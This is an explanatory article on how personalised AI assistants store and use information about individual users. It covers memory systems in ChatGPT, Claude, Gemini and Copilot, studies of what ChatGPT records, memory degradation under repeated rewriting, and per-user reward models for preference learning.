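# Personalised AI Systems Built Around One User: Design, Influence on the User, and Safety

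## What is a personalised AI system?

A personalised AI system is a chatbot or software agent whose behaviour depends on stored or learned information about one user. For example, a cook who mentions a nut allergy gets recipes without nuts months later. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalisation as conditioning a language model's output on user-specific signals, such as a profile, earlier dialogues or inferred preferences. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can all now carry such information from one session to the next.

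A personalised AI system is usefully defined as one that draws on personal information, whether the user supplied it or the system inferred it. This definition includes an assistant that searches its user's email, a model trained on one person's letters, and a model meant to pass for that person in a chat. In a broader sense, every chatbot personalises its answers, because it responds to what the user has just typed. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank on data policy, acknowledges this broader sense in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* before discussing the narrower one.

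### From language model to assistant

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a document, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process. A token is a fragment of text, about 3.5 English characters in Claude's case, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The computation uses weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a neural network act on one another. A large model has billions of them. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody repeats it for a single customer, so personalisation starts from an existing model.

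A model fresh from pre-training can write in many voices. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that much of the text the model has to predict comes from people or describes them, and predicting people well requires some representation of what they want and how they write. A pre-trained version of Claude completed one story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has been seeking the same job for months and sends a lukewarm reference. The Anthropic paper uses the word "persona" for each character, fictional or real, that a model can simulate in this way. A model that can continue a speech by Barack Obama can in principle continue an unknown person's letters, given enough of them.

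To turn this model into an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and a character named "Assistant", and have the model write the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the weights to improve those lines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and further training shifts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The result is the Assistant persona, the helpful character that every new user encounters by default. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines this one character and leaves the underlying simulator much as it was, though they are unsure how complete that account is and how long it will stay true.

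Developers have already fitted the model to human preferences before the user starts using it, but those preferences belong to the people who ranked its responses and the company that told them what to look for.

A finished product contains more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Many systems also have filters that block harmful requests or answers. The term "deployed assistant" means the whole product as the public uses it, including hidden instructions and memory. A finding about the model alone may not hold for the deployed assistant.

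### Where the information sits

Information about a user can shape a model's answer either through the text the model processes when it answers or through the model's weights.

The text has to fit into the context window, which is the amount a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's flagship models hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The software sends the whole window again at every turn of the conversation. Chatting does not change the model's weights, so when the model appears to remember something in a later conversation, it is using text that the software has put back into the window.

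Standing instructions are one such text. A user writes them once ("I teach chemistry; keep answers short") and the software places them before every conversation. OpenAI calls them custom instructions, and its *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) presents them and memory as the two simple ways to adapt the product. Companies also write standing instructions, which most users never read. Memory is also text, but it accumulates from earlier conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday, Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts the note before the user's first message in a new conversation. Products differ in what they keep and where. If the stored text is too long for the context window, software can search it and insert only the passages relevant to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

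Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as one person's emails. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several drawbacks. Fine-tuning needs a lot of data about the user, and there is often little available. The model can overfit, which means that it reproduces accidental features of the sample along with the person's habits. Fine-tuning also takes far more computation than inserting text. A user can read and delete a memory note but cannot do the same with information stored in weights, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that personal data may be difficult to delete once it has been used in training.

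### Personality and personalisation

The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes personalisation from personality. Personalisation means features that adapt to an individual user's preferences, behaviour, history or context, as when Meta AI stores the fact that a user is vegan and uses it in later recipe suggestions. Personality means the human-like traits that a system displays, such as friendliness, terseness or scepticism, sometimes with an invented life story. Anthropic shapes Claude Opus 4's personality for all users through standing instructions, including one not to open an answer by praising the question.

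Some products mix personalisation with personality. In ChatGPT, the menu for choosing a personality is under the heading "Personalization", and OpenAI explains on its help page that a saved memory asking for serious replies may override the style the user picked. A reasonable way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question with the same settings but a different user's history. Whatever changes in the answer is personalisation, and the manner that stays the same is personality.

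Personalisation and a human-like character raise different problems. Personalisation involves collecting and storing data, some of it intimate, while a human-like character can win trust and attachment without any data. The Forum observes that the two reinforce each other when combined. A companion that brings up last month's bad news gives a stronger impression that it cares, and a warm manner encourages the user to confide more, which adds to the data stored.

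### An assistant, a companion and an imitation

Personal Intelligence, a feature that Google launched in January 2026, personalises the chatbot Gemini by connecting it to the user's Gmail, photos, search and YouTube history (Fortune, 2026). Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of Josh Woodward, a Google vice-president, who was in line at a tyre shop when he realised that he did not know the tyre size of his 2019 Honda minivan. According to ChannelNews, in *Google Gemini Just Got Smarter About You*, Gemini found the size in his Gmail and Photos and suggested tyres for daily driving and for all weathers. The anecdote is Google's own, but it shows what the product is meant to do. Android Authority reports that Gemini consults a user's mail and photos to answer questions but that Google does not train the model on them, so if Google's account is right, the personalisation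 did not come from the model's weights. Google also admits that the system can get people wrong, for example by concluding that a parent who only supports a golfing child loves golf.

Replika, an app from the San Francisco company Luka, is a companion whose character the user chooses. It began as a way to reconnect with a loved one who had died, according to *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Users now pick its looks, hobbies and traits (the trait "Sassy" costs coins or gems), and choose whether it is a friend, romantic partner, sibling or mentor. They also write a backstory, preferably in the third person and in positive statements ("Catrina loves hiking"), because Replika cautions that the software handles negatives poorly. Nearly all of these choices shape the companion's personality, although Replika uses the word "personalize" for them.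 The app also gathers information about its user, and Replika tells customers to expect a closer fit by around level 30, so some personalisation develops over time.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalised agents, which are tools customised for a person, from personal agents, which replicate that person's voice and reasoning. The paper describes a personal agent that imitates one of its authors, using a prompted language model and retrieval from ten years of that author's messages. In a study with twenty of the author's friends and colleagues, an interrogator chatted by text with two hidden partners and had to say which was the author. When the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, interrogators picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Random guessing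 would often produce results at least this lopsided (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26), so the study does not establish whether the system outperforms a friend or whether friends can tell it from the real person.

Such an imitation is also called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin as a model built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that person would, and notes that every twin loses something of its original. The size of the loss depends on how it is measured. In one project the paper describes, researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later, so a score of 1.0 would mean the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Models given only demographic facts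 scored 0.74, so most of the twins' score could be reached without the interviews.

An assistant and an imitation of its user should be tested differently, because a good assistant often supplies what the user could not. A perfect imitation of Woodward would have been no help at the tyre shop, because Woodward himself did not know the tyre size.

### One question, two users

Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field, put the common structure into one line:

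*y* = LLM(*x*, *U*, *M*)

Here *x* is the user's question, *U* the user profile, *M* the memory and *y* the answer. Two earlier steps produce *U* and *M*. The profile is *U* = *f*(*S*), where *S* is the information available about the user and *f* is any process that condenses it, perhaps into fields such as "age: 30", a descriptive paragraph, or a summary of past ratings and clicks. The memory is *M* = *g*(*H*), where *H* is the sequence of past interactions and *g* organises them for later use. *M* keeps more detail than *U* but takes up more space. The weights are part of the function "LLM", so fine-tuning on one user changes the function itself, whereas profiles and memories change only its inputs.

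Suppose two people ask a personalised AI system, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Ana's profile records that she is 29 and likes short answers, and her memory holds some conversations about marathon training. Ben's profile records that he is 71 and likes to hear reasons, and his memory contains a note from March that he has started taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The system tells Ana in two sentences that she generally can, at the dose on the packet, unless a warning printed there applies to her. It gives Ben a paragraph advising him not to take ibuprofen until he has spoken to a doctor or pharmacist, because combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

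The question *x*, the weights and the pharmacology are the same in both cases, and if Ana asked about warfarin, she should be told the same thing about it. The answers differ in length, manner and advice, but only the advice matters to Ben's health. Luo and colleagues make the general point with guidance on medication dosage, which can suit one user and harm another. A chatbot with no profile would have given both users a list of warnings and left Ben to work out which applied to him. Personalisation moves that step, and the chance of getting it wrong, from the user to the system. If the note in March came from a question about his wife's prescription, Ben receives a warning meant for her. It is worse if the software fails to retrieve the note, because he may then receive Ana's answer.

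How strongly *U* and *M* affect an answer also depends on the instructions given to the model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two sample sets of instructions. Under the milder set, the model should use memories where they are relevant and may frame factual answers personally "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". The more insistent set tells the model always to look for a link to the user's life, and to omit a memory only when it is completely unrelated and would mislead. With the second set, Ana's answer about headaches would probably mention marathons, and an answer about mortgage rates quite possibly would too.

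The formula needs only small changes to cover companions and imitations. A companion takes another input, the character its user chose. An imitation can use the same *U* and *M* as an assistant, but is instructed to answer as the person would instead of helping them.

All of these designs raise three questions. The first is whether to put information about a person into the prompt, a searchable store or the weights, and how well each option works. The second is how these systems affect their users. An assistant with Ben's file might become more useful to him or merely more agreeable, and it might in time change what he wants. The third is how much we can learn about the assistants that companies deploy from the results of hobbyists who build such systems for themselves. Hobbyists usually work without a company's hidden instructions and filters, and usually test their systems only on themselves.

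## How do assistants remember their users?

Besides the user's standing instructions, an assistant can draw on four sources of information from outside the current conversation. Saved facts are short notes, such as "User is vegetarian", that the software keeps in a list. An inferred profile is a summary the software writes from many past chats and revises as new ones arrive. Old conversations are also stored whole, and the assistant can search them for a passage when a question seems to need it. Connections to mail, photos or files let it search material the user never typed into a chat.

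A saved fact stays as written until somebody edits it, but a line in a summary may change or disappear when the summary is next revised. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer who had treated saved facts as a "lightweight configuration layer" found the move to a summary disruptive.

### A trip to Singapore

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, illustrates the whole cycle with a user who says, "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July."

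The first step is extraction, in which the model picks out something worth keeping. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it took notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model calls an internal tool named "bio" and passes it the text to save. The software then stores that text, for example "User is travelling to Singapore in July", separately from the chat. If the note omits the year or the return date, that information isn't available to the later steps.

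A list of such notes grows long and repetitive, so many systems consolidate it by merging, shortening and rewriting the entries. Luo and colleagues warn that repetition can otherwise make the relevant detail harder to retrieve. ChatGPT consolidates its notes through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, introduced in April 2025 and rebuilt in 2026. It uses many past chats to keep a current picture of the user, so the Singapore trip now appears alongside preferences that came up in planning other trips: wildlife photography, strong air conditioning, and a quiet dinner over a crowded bar.

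Some weeks later the user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Retrieval selects the stored text relevant to the request. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this happens only when personal context is likely to improve the response. The software inserts the selected text into the context window with the question, and the model answers from both. In OpenAI's demonstration, the model without memory suggested neighbourhood walks, cocktails and a beach. With memory, it planned a day around a bird park and the Night Safari, and warned that hawker centres might not suit someone who dislikes cramped seating.

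In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user who is home in California after a trip to Singapore asks for takeaway food that is still open. ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery. The software extracted, stored and retrieved the fact about the trip correctly, but it was no longer true. OpenAI designed dreaming to prevent this by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. This update is possible because the trip has a date. A separation or a new job has no date attached in advance, so the software can't account for it until the user mentions it.

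### What the four big assistants keep

By late 2026 ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Its summary page shows the highlights, but OpenAI says the page may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes a fact come up less often without deleting it. To remove a fact, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first appeared, and every copy in other chats, files and connected apps.

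Anthropic rebuilt Claude's memory for individual users in August 2026. The old version refreshed a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The new one writes short topic files during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September, where the next conversation has the new date. By default, Claude keeps no notes on health, race, religion, politics and similar subjects. A gluten allergy is a fact about health, so Claude will not remember it for next week's meal plan until the user turns sensitive topics on. Even then, Claude does not keep some information, including criminal history and immigration status. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users can also have Claude search their old chats.

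Gemini's personalisation is optional, and users choose which Google apps to connect. They can also save facts directly, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini Live, the voice mode, successfully referred to earlier chats when 9to5Google tried it.

Microsoft's consumer Copilot can also recall a user's communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version tied to the company's office software, saves key information automatically when memory is on. Microsoft says it also merges related memories and updates outdated ones.

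The controls look much alike in the menus, but they leave different things behind.

| Product and source | What the user can inspect | Switching memory off | Deleting a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, according to OpenAI | A summary that may be incomplete, and sources under some answers | Keeps past chats, which may feed memory again if the user turns it back on | Leaves any separate saved memory |
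| Claude, according to Anthropic | Every topic file | "Pause" keeps the files unused; "reset" deletes them | Leaves the files made from that chat |
| Gemini, according to Google | Saved facts, and a memory summary | Users can disconnect apps one at a time | Necessary for removing a fact from a connected app, if the chat contains it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Microsoft | Saved memories | Stops their use but does not remove them | Leaves saved memories |

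Deleting a conversation with Claude used to remove it from Claude's memory summary too. Claude now keeps memories in separate files, which are easier to read and correct but don't depend on the chat they came from, so a user who deletes a conversation also has to delete any memories saved from it. ChatGPT and Claude both offer temporary chats that create no memories. OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

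### What ChatGPT wrote down

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and Europe. They recruited these users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to the researchers. These histories record each use of the bio tool, which ChatGPT uses to save memories. The researchers recovered 2,050 memory entries from 65 participants and found none for the other 15.

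Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT initiated the rest. The researchers detected requests by searching for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they could have missed requests that were worded differently, though hardly enough to make requested entries as common as unrequested ones. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that over 95% of entries in histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were unrequested. It also relied on keywords, though it allowed for misspellings, so it has the same weakness.

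OpenAI's rules let ChatGPT save useful details without being asked, but the company had not always made this clear. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defined saved memories as details the user had "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. The current help page covers both requested and unrequested memories.

Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. Most of this is less alarming than it sounds, because the category includes ordinary preferences and goals. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and emotions in 14%. Some entries are intimate, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times". In October 2026 a post on X claimed that ChatGPT was "secretly writing a psychological profile of every user". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) corrected the claim, explaining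 that the study describes entries in one data set and does not show that ChatGPT holds a comprehensive profile of everyone.

Dash and colleagues also found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of entries, and data in the law's special categories, most often health, in 7%. OpenAI's policy was to leave out sensitive details unless the user asked to have them saved. But 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 144, and users requested only 84 entries, so requests cannot account for all the sensitive ones. These percentages are less certain than the count of requests because GPT-4o assigned the labels. It agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories and 93% on the psychological ones.

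It is harder to tell how accurate the notes were. The paper reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's context, but it measures grounding by the share of a memory's words that occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A note can therefore score well even if its conclusion is wrong. In a separate check of whether each note followed from the conversation, GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, although some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Another asked for a more interesting occupation for somebody, apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved the invented career. Mistakes about health matter more, and Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's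 notes turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits.

Both studies cover the bio tool and use data from before the June 2026 system. That system gathers context in the background without waiting for a request, so the share of unrequested memories has probably not fallen since.

### How reliably the facts come back

OpenAI tests how well ChatGPT's memory recalls facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's results for its 2025 and 2026 systems. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. "Long-term accuracy", which apparently measures how well the memory accounts for the passage of time, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

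On these figures, the newer system still fails more than a quarter of the preference tests. Preferences are probably harder than facts because the user's question often gives no hint of them. Someone who asks what will fit "my photography setup" tells the assistant what to look up, but someone who asks for meal ideas may not mention being vegetarian.

OpenAI designed these tests and ran them on its own product, so they are better evidence that ChatGPT has improved than of how it compares with Claude or Gemini. The recall test, as OpenAI describes it, also uses only prompts that require some fact about the user, and the model earns credit for using that fact correctly. An assistant that also brought the fact into answers where it was irrelevant could still get a perfect score.

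### When rewriting spoils the notes

A memory that works in its first month may no longer work after a year of revisions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how repeated updates affect the memories of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. These memories were lessons from earlier tasks, such as how to solve a type of puzzle, and contained no facts about a person.

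In the clearest experiment, GPT-5.4 was tested on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. It solved all 19 without memory. It was then given the correct solutions and asked to write lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, even though the correct solutions were available at every revision.

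The result on the 19 puzzles probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers selected puzzles that the model had solved, and it may have solved some by luck. They also ran a wider set of 33 puzzles ten times. On these, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point loss is smaller than the headline result but still large.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the updating process and measured GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps.

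| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Each rewrite loses some detail, and the next rewrite starts from that less detailed version. Some lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. Others mixed up unrelated tasks or fitted a few examples so closely that they failed on simple variations.

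This pattern appears across several models and memory designs. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published memory systems, and the performance of each fell from its peak in at least one setting. They also let four stronger models manage their own memories, and all four improved at first and then got worse. By step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than they had without memory, and GLM 5.2 was back to its starting score. Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead, at 48% compared with 40% without memory. Repeated consolidation can therefore make a model perform worse than it would without memory, but it does not always.

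*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, groups this result with several other studies in which memory did harm over long runs. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports that an agent with a frozen memory store performs consistently, while one that keeps updating its store declines. One proposed explanation is that rewritten entries grow more alike until retrieval cannot tell them apart, but according to the paper's title, that similarity does not predict the collapse.

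The percentages can't be assumed to hold for personal assistants, because a note such as "User is vegetarian" needs less rewriting than a rule for solving puzzles, and the user can correct it. But this kind of loss is still worrying. In the earlier example of Ben and the blood thinner, a note that he "asked about warfarin for his wife" becomes dangerous if a rewrite shortens it to "takes warfarin". Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records as evidence and consolidating selectively. ChatGPT and Claude keep past chats unless the user deletes them, but it is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether each revision of the ChatGPT summary starts from those chats or from the previous summary.

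### Everyday mistakes

According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. After the couple separated, he had to tell the chatbot so that it would leave his wife out of a future trip. When he later asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce was stretching him thin, and when he complained about a day at work, it blamed the divorce again. It also used his diet to choose restaurant recommendations when he was on holiday. Mike Taylor, a British consultant in New Jersey, once mentioned that he was an expat and later received a tip about where to find a "proper pint", although he had moved to America for the American bars.

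In these cases the stored fact was true, but the chatbot used it at the wrong times. A divorce is plausibly related to schedules, stress, money and travel, so a system that searches for related memories will keep finding it. Deleting the memory would solve that problem, but the chatbot would then include his wife in the trip again. Google and OpenAI now let users keep a fact while asking the assistant to stop bringing it up, which is a better fix for this kind of error.

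In the newspaper's hypothetical example, a parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms, and weeks later the chatbot tailors its productivity advice to attention difficulties it attributes to the parent. Google's example of the golfing parent is also hypothetical, but the Nirvana entry is a documented case of the same error, in which the assistant treats a question about something as a fact about the person asking. Shared accounts can also cause mix-ups, since one partner's job search can appear in the other's answers.

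Del Rosario could see which memory was behind the bad advice. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries about influence that users cannot detect. In the article's hypothetical example, a user mentions money worries and later asks for career advice. The chatbot steers her towards better-paid jobs without saying why, so she cannot tell that the advice would otherwise have been different. Joseph says "we don't really know how much" memory affects results. He and Taylor keep it switched off.

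Del Rosario kept memory on, and he still likes it when a chatbot planning a road trip remembers that his children need car seats. But he now uses separate chatbots for different parts of his life and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. Claude's projects allow a similar separation within one product, because each project has its own memory.

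## How can a model be trained on one person?

A model with memory still uses the same weights for every user, and developers have fitted those weights to an average of many people's preferences. When people disagree, a model fitted to the average can serve a large minority badly. This is the main reason to train a model, or a small part of one, on a single person.

### What averaging does to a minority

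A reward model gives each answer a score *r*. Developers fit these scores to people's choices between two answers, *a* and *b*, with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. When *z* is the gap between two scores, equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap gives a probability closer to 0 or 1. The gap can also be calculated from the choices. If they give a probability P, the gap is ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds.

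When developers train the assistant towards high scores, they add a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Write π_ref(*y*) for the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best balance between score and penalty is

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The smaller β is, the more the reward decides.

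Suppose that 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Short answers win 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 between short and long answers. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to answer either way, the odds of a short answer after training are exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The assistant therefore gives short answers about 98% of the time, even to the 40% of users who always prefer long ones.

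A stronger penalty does not solve this. At β = 1, the assistant would give short answers 60% of the time, matching the population, but it would do so regardless of who was asking. A hint in the text does help, because reward models score an answer together with its question. A user who writes "explain at length" can therefore still get a long answer. The minority loses out when nothing in the context window shows what they want.

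Pooling also discards information. The same gap of 0.41 would result if every user were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer six times in ten. In that case, the 98% assistant would not bother anyone much. The reward model gets no information about who made each choice, so it cannot distinguish between these populations.

The remedy is to give each user *i* their own reward function, *r*ᵢ. If a user picks the short answer nine times in ten, the reward gap is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of short answers. A user with the opposite habit has the same gap in favour of long ones, and each gets their usual favourite almost every time. But the same arithmetic now applies to one person's choices, so a user who wants a long answer one time in ten will almost never get it, unless the model can work out from the question when they want one.

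### The argument for individual preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers should stop using average preferences as their target. It gives a similar example, in which 60% of the people rating answers want directness and 40% want caveats, and points out that the losses add up across traits. If three traits each split 60 to 40 independently, only 0.6³, or about 22%, of users would be in the majority on all three. The other 78% would get something they did not want on at least one trait.

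Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, since reward models work with continuous scores and probabilities. This leaves the weaker point that any way of combining preferences involves choosing whose preferences count. At present, these are mostly the preferences of English-speaking, Western and educated raters.

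Gârbacea answers six objections, one of which is that current assistants already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. She replies that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that overall satisfaction hides the people whom the average serves worst. This is fair, but it doesn't establish how much those people are losing. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea. It looks at the five people who had rated the most in a collection of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of the five dissented in 49% of comparisons, yet the majority's choice matched each person's own between 81% and 87% of the time. Some of the mismatch is inconsistency, because people don't always repeat their own choices. An average therefore serves most people tolerably for summaries, though advice on politics or grief might divide them more.

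Gârbacea answers the objection that raw capability should come first by arguing that an explanation pitched at the wrong level has failed, however capable the model. She answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn by arguing that some, such as a liking for plain language, last for years, while others depend on the situation, and that a good system would model the two kinds separately. This is a reasonable aim, but it makes the data problem harder, because a system needs more examples to learn when a preference applies than to learn that it exists.

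She answers another objection, cost, by pointing to cheap per-user adapters and to S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of them at once from a single graphics processor. The last two objections are that personalisation would destroy shared standards and make manipulation easier. She answers both with bounded personalisation, in which style, tone and level of detail may vary with the user, while factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everybody. She adds that a uniform assistant manipulates people too, by making them more alike. This may be true, but outsiders can inspect an influence that is the same for everyone more easily than one that differs for each user.

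Dong and colleagues found that personalising a reward model could lower performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. Those losses would also affect users with ordinary tastes, so the evidence doesn't quite support Gârbacea's claim that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses.

### A reward model with a few weights per user

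The obvious way to learn one person's reward is to train a separate reward model on that person's choices. Ordinary reward models need thousands of comparisons, and few people will sit through that many. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, get by with 10 to 20, by assuming that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients:

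*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = λᵢ¹φ¹(*x*, *y*) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(*x*, *y*)

Each φ is a base reward function that scores answer *y* to question *x* on one quality. All users share these functions, but the weights λ are specific to user *i*. For example, a user might have a weight of −2 for length and +1 for formality. For this user, a long, formal answer that scores 1 on both gets a total reward of −1. A short, formal answer that scores −1 on length and 1 on formality gets 3. The difference is 4, so the formula predicts a probability of σ(4), or 98%, that the user will pick the short answer.

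The researchers derive the base functions from users' choices instead of writing them by hand. They start with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, with a 1 or 0 in each cell to show which answer the user chose. They split the table into user weights and base functions, much as a film service splits ratings into viewers' tastes and films' qualities, then refine both to fit the choices better. When they asked GPT-4 to label the functions, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal". Using more than six functions improved performance little.

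For a new user, the functions stay fixed and the system estimates only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression. Overfitting is still possible. If someone answers five questions and picks the shorter answer every time, a more extreme weight on length always fits the data better, so no finite value is best. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore penalise large weights, which keeps the estimate moderate until there is more evidence.

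The language model doesn't change. In one version, it writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest personal score. Each user needs very little storage, but each reply takes more computation.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried the method on 28 volunteers, who chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the weights, and the other 15 tested them. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That is a clear gain from a few minutes' work, although the sample is small and GPT-4o is now an old model. The base functions were learned from simulated users, so functions learned from real people might do better.

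A user could also write down what they want. On data from PRISM, a collection of opinions about chatbot answers from people in many countries, answers that followed the participants' own written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Answers based on the learned weights won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. People may be better at choosing between answers than at describing what they want. But language models judged the answers and supplied many of the preferences in this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the volunteers' choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a very similar design, with shared features and a few coefficients for each new user.

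Other systems summarise the user in a latent variable, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. In variational preference learning, one network produces this list from a handful of the user's choices, and the reward model takes it as an extra input. A new user requires only one pass through the network, with no regression. In a test with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found the two approaches level after 5 choices, at 77% and 78% wins over the unpersonalised model. The weighted functions gained more from extra choices, reaching 85% after 20, compared with 80% for variational preference learning. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also feeds the latent variable to the model that writes the answers, which then learns to behave differently for different users.

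Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three data sets. When there was plenty of data, the best shared method improved on a separate reward model for each person by at most 6%. It learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for every user in the training data, so it cannot be used for people who join later. Variational preference learning can, but it predicted choices less accurately. A company that regularly gains new customers would probably accept the lower accuracy.

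### Choosing what to ask

If each user will answer only 15 questions, the choice of questions matters. Active learning means choosing the questions whose answers the system would learn the most from.

Shenfeld and colleagues' system keeps a best estimate of the user's weights, along with the range of weights that remains plausible given the user's choices so far. It then asks the user to choose between two answers whose relative scores vary most across that range. Once it is fairly clear that a user likes short answers, comparing another short answer with a long one adds little information, so the system offers two answers of equal length that differ in formality. The model can write pairs with the required differences, so the system doesn't have to find them in a collection. With this method, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

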